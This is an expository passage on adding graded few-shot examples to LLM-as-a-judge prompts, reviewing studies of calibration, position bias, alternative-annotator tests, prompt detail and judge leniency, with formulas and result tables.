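A well-calibrated confidence score is much less useful for choosing which verdicts people should check if it doesn't reliably rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones. When Badshah and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, its stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probability (ECE of 0.096 versus 0.185) but ranked verdicts worse (AUROC of 0.484 versus 0.741). A threshold on stated confidence would have kept verdicts that were no more accurate than a random selection.

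## Putting graded examples in the judge's prompt

The labelled cases that a user collects to set a threshold can also serve as few-shot examples in the judge's prompt. With current models, adding a handful helps little on most tasks and sometimes does harm. The examples help most clearly when people share a standard that the judge would not apply without them.

### What examples can teach and what they can distort

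The simplest thing an example shows is the reply format, such as a single letter after "Verdict:". Current models rarely need an example for that. Examples can also show how people use the scale. Suppose a judge's scores have mean $m_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the human scores have $m_h$ and $\sigma_h$, and the correlation between them is r. The judge's mean squared error is then

$$(m_s - m_h)^2 + (\sigma_s - \sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_s\sigma_h(1 - r)$$

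If people average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the error is 1.00 + 0.16 + 0.96 = 2.12. Examples that only taught the judge to match the human mean and spread would cut it to 0.64, though the judge would rank the responses no better than before. (A user with labelled cases could get much the same effect by fitting a line from the judge's scores to the human ones.)

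Examples can also improve the ranking if they convey the standard that the annotators applied. A graded case in which a bare correct answer scores higher than a thorough wrong one shows the judge how to weigh correctness against presentation. An instruction can do that too, so examples are most useful for standards that are hard to put into words.

The judge may also learn things that the user didn't mean to teach. If most of the examples end in "B", the judge may lean towards B. Suppose they add a constant b to the log-odds of that verdict:

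$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = \operatorname{logit}(p) + b$$

With b = 1, a probability of 0.40 for B rises to 0.64, which flips the verdict, while 0.05 rises only to 0.13. This kind of skew therefore does the most damage in close cases. The order of the examples can have a similar effect if the judge gives more weight to the last one.

### More consistent verdicts without more agreement

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried using examples to reduce position bias. They sampled two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. The few-shot prompt contained three graded comparisons: one that A won, one that B won and one tie.

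With graded examples in the prompt, GPT-4's position consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5% (from 52 pairs to 62), and Claude-v1's rose from 23.8% to 63.7%. Claude-v1 got most of that gain from a simpler change: giving the two assistants different names in the prompt, with no examples, raised its consistency to 56.2%. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent with examples, but its remaining bias shifted from the first position to the second.

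GPT-4's agreement with people barely changed, probably for several reasons. Two samples from the same model are often equally good, so GPT-4 may have learned from the third example to call more ties. The agreement test used answers from six models of very different quality, and the order of answers matters less when their quality differs a lot. GPT-4 was already consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 had also written the judgements in the examples, so it could not learn from them how people's standards differ from its own.

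Adding examples lengthened the prompts and made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues kept the version without examples as their default. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiments, examples also used far more compute than reasoning mode and brought less than half the gain.

### Whether a judge can stand in for an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the judge is as good as another person would be, which agreement with a majority label doesn't show. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 cases.

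The test leaves out one person at a time and asks who is closer to the remaining people, the judge or the person left out. Suppose three people give a summary 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. With the third person left out, the judge's root mean squared distance from the other two scores is 0.71 and that person's is 1.58, so the judge wins this case. Let $\rho_j^{f}$ be the share of cases in which the judge does at least as well as person j, and $\rho_j^{h}$ the share in which person j does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats person j if the data show, beyond chance, that

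$$\rho_j^{f} > \rho_j^{h} - \varepsilon$$

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost, from 0.1 when the people are crowd workers to 0.2 when they are experts. A judge that beats at least half of the people passes. To compare judges with each other, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^{f}$ over all the people and call the result the advantage probability.

They compared a plain prompt with three alternatives: four randomly chosen examples with their majority labels, a chain-of-thought prompt, and an ensemble that takes the majority label across models and prompts. The table shows the advantage probability, averaged over Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows a single ensemble of all four.

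| Dataset | Plain | Four examples | Chain of thought | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between words (WAX) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Emotional support (LGBTeen) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot comparisons (MT-Bench) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Quality of prompts (10k Prompts) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

In Calderon and colleagues' study, nearly all of the benefit from examples is on SummEval. On the other four datasets the average gain is about 0.015, and GPT-4o fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on LGBTeen. The paper concludes that examples generally help, while chain of thought and ensembles bring no similar benefit. The ensemble beat the average judge given four examples on three of the five datasets, but the best single judge with examples beat the ensemble on four.

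On SummEval, the examples brought the judges' score distributions closer to the human ones, and two judges passed the test, which none had passed without examples. The average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.48 to 0.59, which suggests that much of the improvement was in how the judges used the scale. A judge can also get a high advantage probability by giving the most common scores. Without examples, and on the full dataset, Mistral-7B had the highest advantage probability on SummEval (0.62) but the lowest correlation with human scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of human scores. Some of the gain from examples may therefore have come from learning which scores are common.

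### From zero to fifteen examples

A successor to this test covers newer models and corrects for chance agreement. In *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the people who label one case need not be the ones who label the next. The procedure draws three human labels for each case, replaces one of them with the judge's, and compares the agreement within the mixed panel, $R_m$, with the agreement among the people, $R_h$. Both are values of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters. The procedure repeats this on 300 random resamples of the cases, and the judge passes if

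$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of them. With human agreement of 0.60, replacing one person may therefore cost at most 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With five examples in the prompt, judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, the same share as with a chain of thought and slightly below the 37.3% for a plain prompt. A majority vote over the three prompts reached 41.3%. Adding examples raised the share of datasets on which Gemini 3.1 Pro passed from 65% to 80%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 41% to 29%.

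The differences between tasks are more informative. The table shows five of the text datasets, with the mixed panel's agreement averaged over the same eleven judges.

| Dataset | People only | Plain prompt | Five examples | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 11 of 11 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 8 of 11 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4 of 11 |
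| SummEval | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2 of 11 |
| MultiPref (chatbot preferences) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2 of 11 |

On Loneliness, people agree almost perfectly, but the judges did not do much better than random labelling without examples. A judge that labelled at random would leave the panel's agreement at roughly 0.90 / 3 = 0.30, because two of the three labels still come from people. Five examples helped every judge, though none came close to passing. On hate speech, the six small open models gained 0.11 on average and the five commercial models gained nothing, which suggests that the examples gave the larger models little new information. On restaurant reviews, there was little room for improvement because the judges' labels were already more consistent with people's than people's were with each other.

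The large benefit on SummEval from the earlier study has disappeared. This may be because the models are newer or the prompts differ, but the measure probably matters too. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't count agreement that arises only because the judge and the human raters favour the same scores, so learning which scores are common does little to raise a judge's alpha.

Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the result changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail decisions changed beyond five. There were two exceptions. Results were more sensitive to the number of examples on EPIC, a set of texts labelled for irony, and two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen examples on SOMOS, a set of ratings of synthetic speech. The SOMOS result means little, because human agreement on that dataset is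 only 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and in their simulations a judge that labels at random starts to pass when agreement falls below 0.1.

More reasoning generally helped, though the results were mixed. For three Gemini models on five datasets, the figure that decides the test rose from an average of 0.02 at low reasoning effort to 0.04 at high effort, and high effort did better in 10 of 15 cases. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 15 tosses about 15% of the time.

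### Detailed prompts on two kinds of task

Users who add examples often add instructions too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested such prompts on ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their base prompt gives the task and the scale in a sentence or two. The short in-context prompt adds guidance and three or four examples. The long one adds a description of each score or verdict, a list of principles, steps to follow and more examples (14 in the classification task).

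In the rating task, judges scored about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the scores with the averages of 10 to 15 human ratings per sentence. The examples in the prompts were sentences on which people had largely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha for sentiment stayed at about 0.96 with every prompt. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one. Most of that rise came with the long prompt's fuller instructions and additional examples, rather than with the first three examples and their guidance.

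Part of the improvement came from explaining an awkward scale. Each judge used four scales. On the one from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Across all four scales, the long prompt cut the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale, it cut the bias only from 0.14 to 0.11.

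In the classification task, judges saw the right answer in their prompt and marked each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the prompt, but leniency fell by 28.9 points. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts. The last two columns are calculated from the error counts and the leniency.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
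|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. About 97 of those 150 came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, neither of which accepted fewer wrong answers. Leniency fell for nine of the ten models.

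Reducing the reasoning effort from the default to low barely changed accuracy (96.5% to 96.4%) or leniency (69.2% to 66.9%). This is unsurprising when the judge is given the right answer, though low effort is not the same as giving a verdict without reasoning first.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the examples, because the instructions changed too. The long prompt includes an instruction to reject an answer that matches the reference if its reasoning contains a critical error. That instruction alone would make a judge stricter. Separating the two effects would require testing a long prompt without examples and a short one with all 14.

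Another problem is that most of the labels came from the judges themselves. Where at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct. They settled only the other 47 answers by hand. The combinations were unanimous on 429 answers, so none of them could be marked wrong on those. If the long prompt, used in a third of the combinations, led some judges to reject an answer for flawed reasoning that the rest overlooked, the majority rule would count those rejections as errors.

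The results look very different in the two groups of answers on which judges disagreed:

| How the answer got its label | Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' majority (124 answers) | Base | 33 | 14 |
| Judges' majority (124 answers) | Long | 20 | 139 |
| By hand (47 answers) | Base | 297 | 62 |
| By hand (47 answers) | Long | 229 | 87 |

Almost all of the extra rejections are on answers whose labels came from the judges themselves. On the answers labelled by hand, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%. There are only 47 of these answers, and the study found no significant effect of prompt detail on accuracy among them, but the gain still weakens the case for Vaugrante and Hagendorff's advice to prefer minimal prompts. That advice is safer for tasks like sentiment, where every prompt worked equally well.

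### Human notes on the same case

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gave judges human annotations of other responses to the same task they were judging. Ordinary examples come from a different case, so the judge has to work out how far they apply. In each task, an AI agent prepares a message or action for a user, and the judge decides whether the response leaks something private or omits something the task needs. Annotators marked leaks and omissions and explained them in their own words. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the annotations as guidance that may be mistaken.

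Four judges from the Gemini and GPT families agreed with each other more when they saw annotations. Their average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. But judges that read the same annotations may repeat the same mistakes, so Tamber and colleagues compared the verdicts with their own labels for 60 responses.

| What the judge saw | Kappa, leaks | Kappa, omissions |
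|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| (Majority of the annotators, no judge) | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because in the third the judge could copy the annotators' labels for the response it was judging. Annotations still improved agreement by 0.08 or 0.09 in the second row. All four judges improved on leaks, but two got slightly worse on omissions. With 60 responses, the results for individual judges are rough.

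The method requires people to annotate every task, so it is worthwhile only if the user will judge many responses to each one, as in a benchmark or in training. Tamber and colleagues used it to train three small models. All three produced more responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything when trained with a judge that read the annotations than with a reward model trained on them. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the share of such responses rose from 19% to 33% with the judge, compared with 26% with the reward model. The judges in the final evaluation also read annotations, which may favour models trained with such a judge. In addition, the reward model never saw the written explanations.

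### Choosing and ordering the examples

Evidence from search engines also favours examples similar to the case being judged. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a recommendation to use many examples from the same query, based on a comparison of seven ways to choose examples for a judge of document relevance. That comparison used one small Llama model. *LLMs as Assessors* itself starts from randomly chosen examples, because a user with a large collection of queries can't label examples for each one.

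When same-case examples are too expensive, the user can choose varied examples instead. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories that takes its examples from a fifth of 97 stories that people had scored on several qualities. The remaining stories are used to check the judge. An algorithm groups stories with similar scores and picks representative ones, so the examples cover different parts of the scale. This should prevent the skew that comes from showing only good stories, but it also makes rare scores look more common than they are.

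*LLMs as Assessors* notes that the choice and order of examples can strongly affect accuracy in tasks such as sentiment classification. None of the judging experiments above isolates order, but a user can easily test it by shuffling the examples and counting the verdicts that change beyond the usual variation between runs. It is best to repeat the test for each judge, because a prompt's effect can differ between judges, as the opposite results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna show. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) varies both the model and the prompt because an earlier multilingual study had analysed prompts with only one judge.

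The effect of examples on calibration is even less certain. The closest evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, whose simulated annotators improved calibration, but their method averaged over several prompts with different examples. A single fixed set of examples could make calibration worse, since a shift of b = 1 turns a confidence of 0.60 into 0.80 without any new evidence about the case. A user who relies on confidence figures should therefore choose the examples first, then fit any recalibration map or threshold on labelled cases that are not in the prompt.
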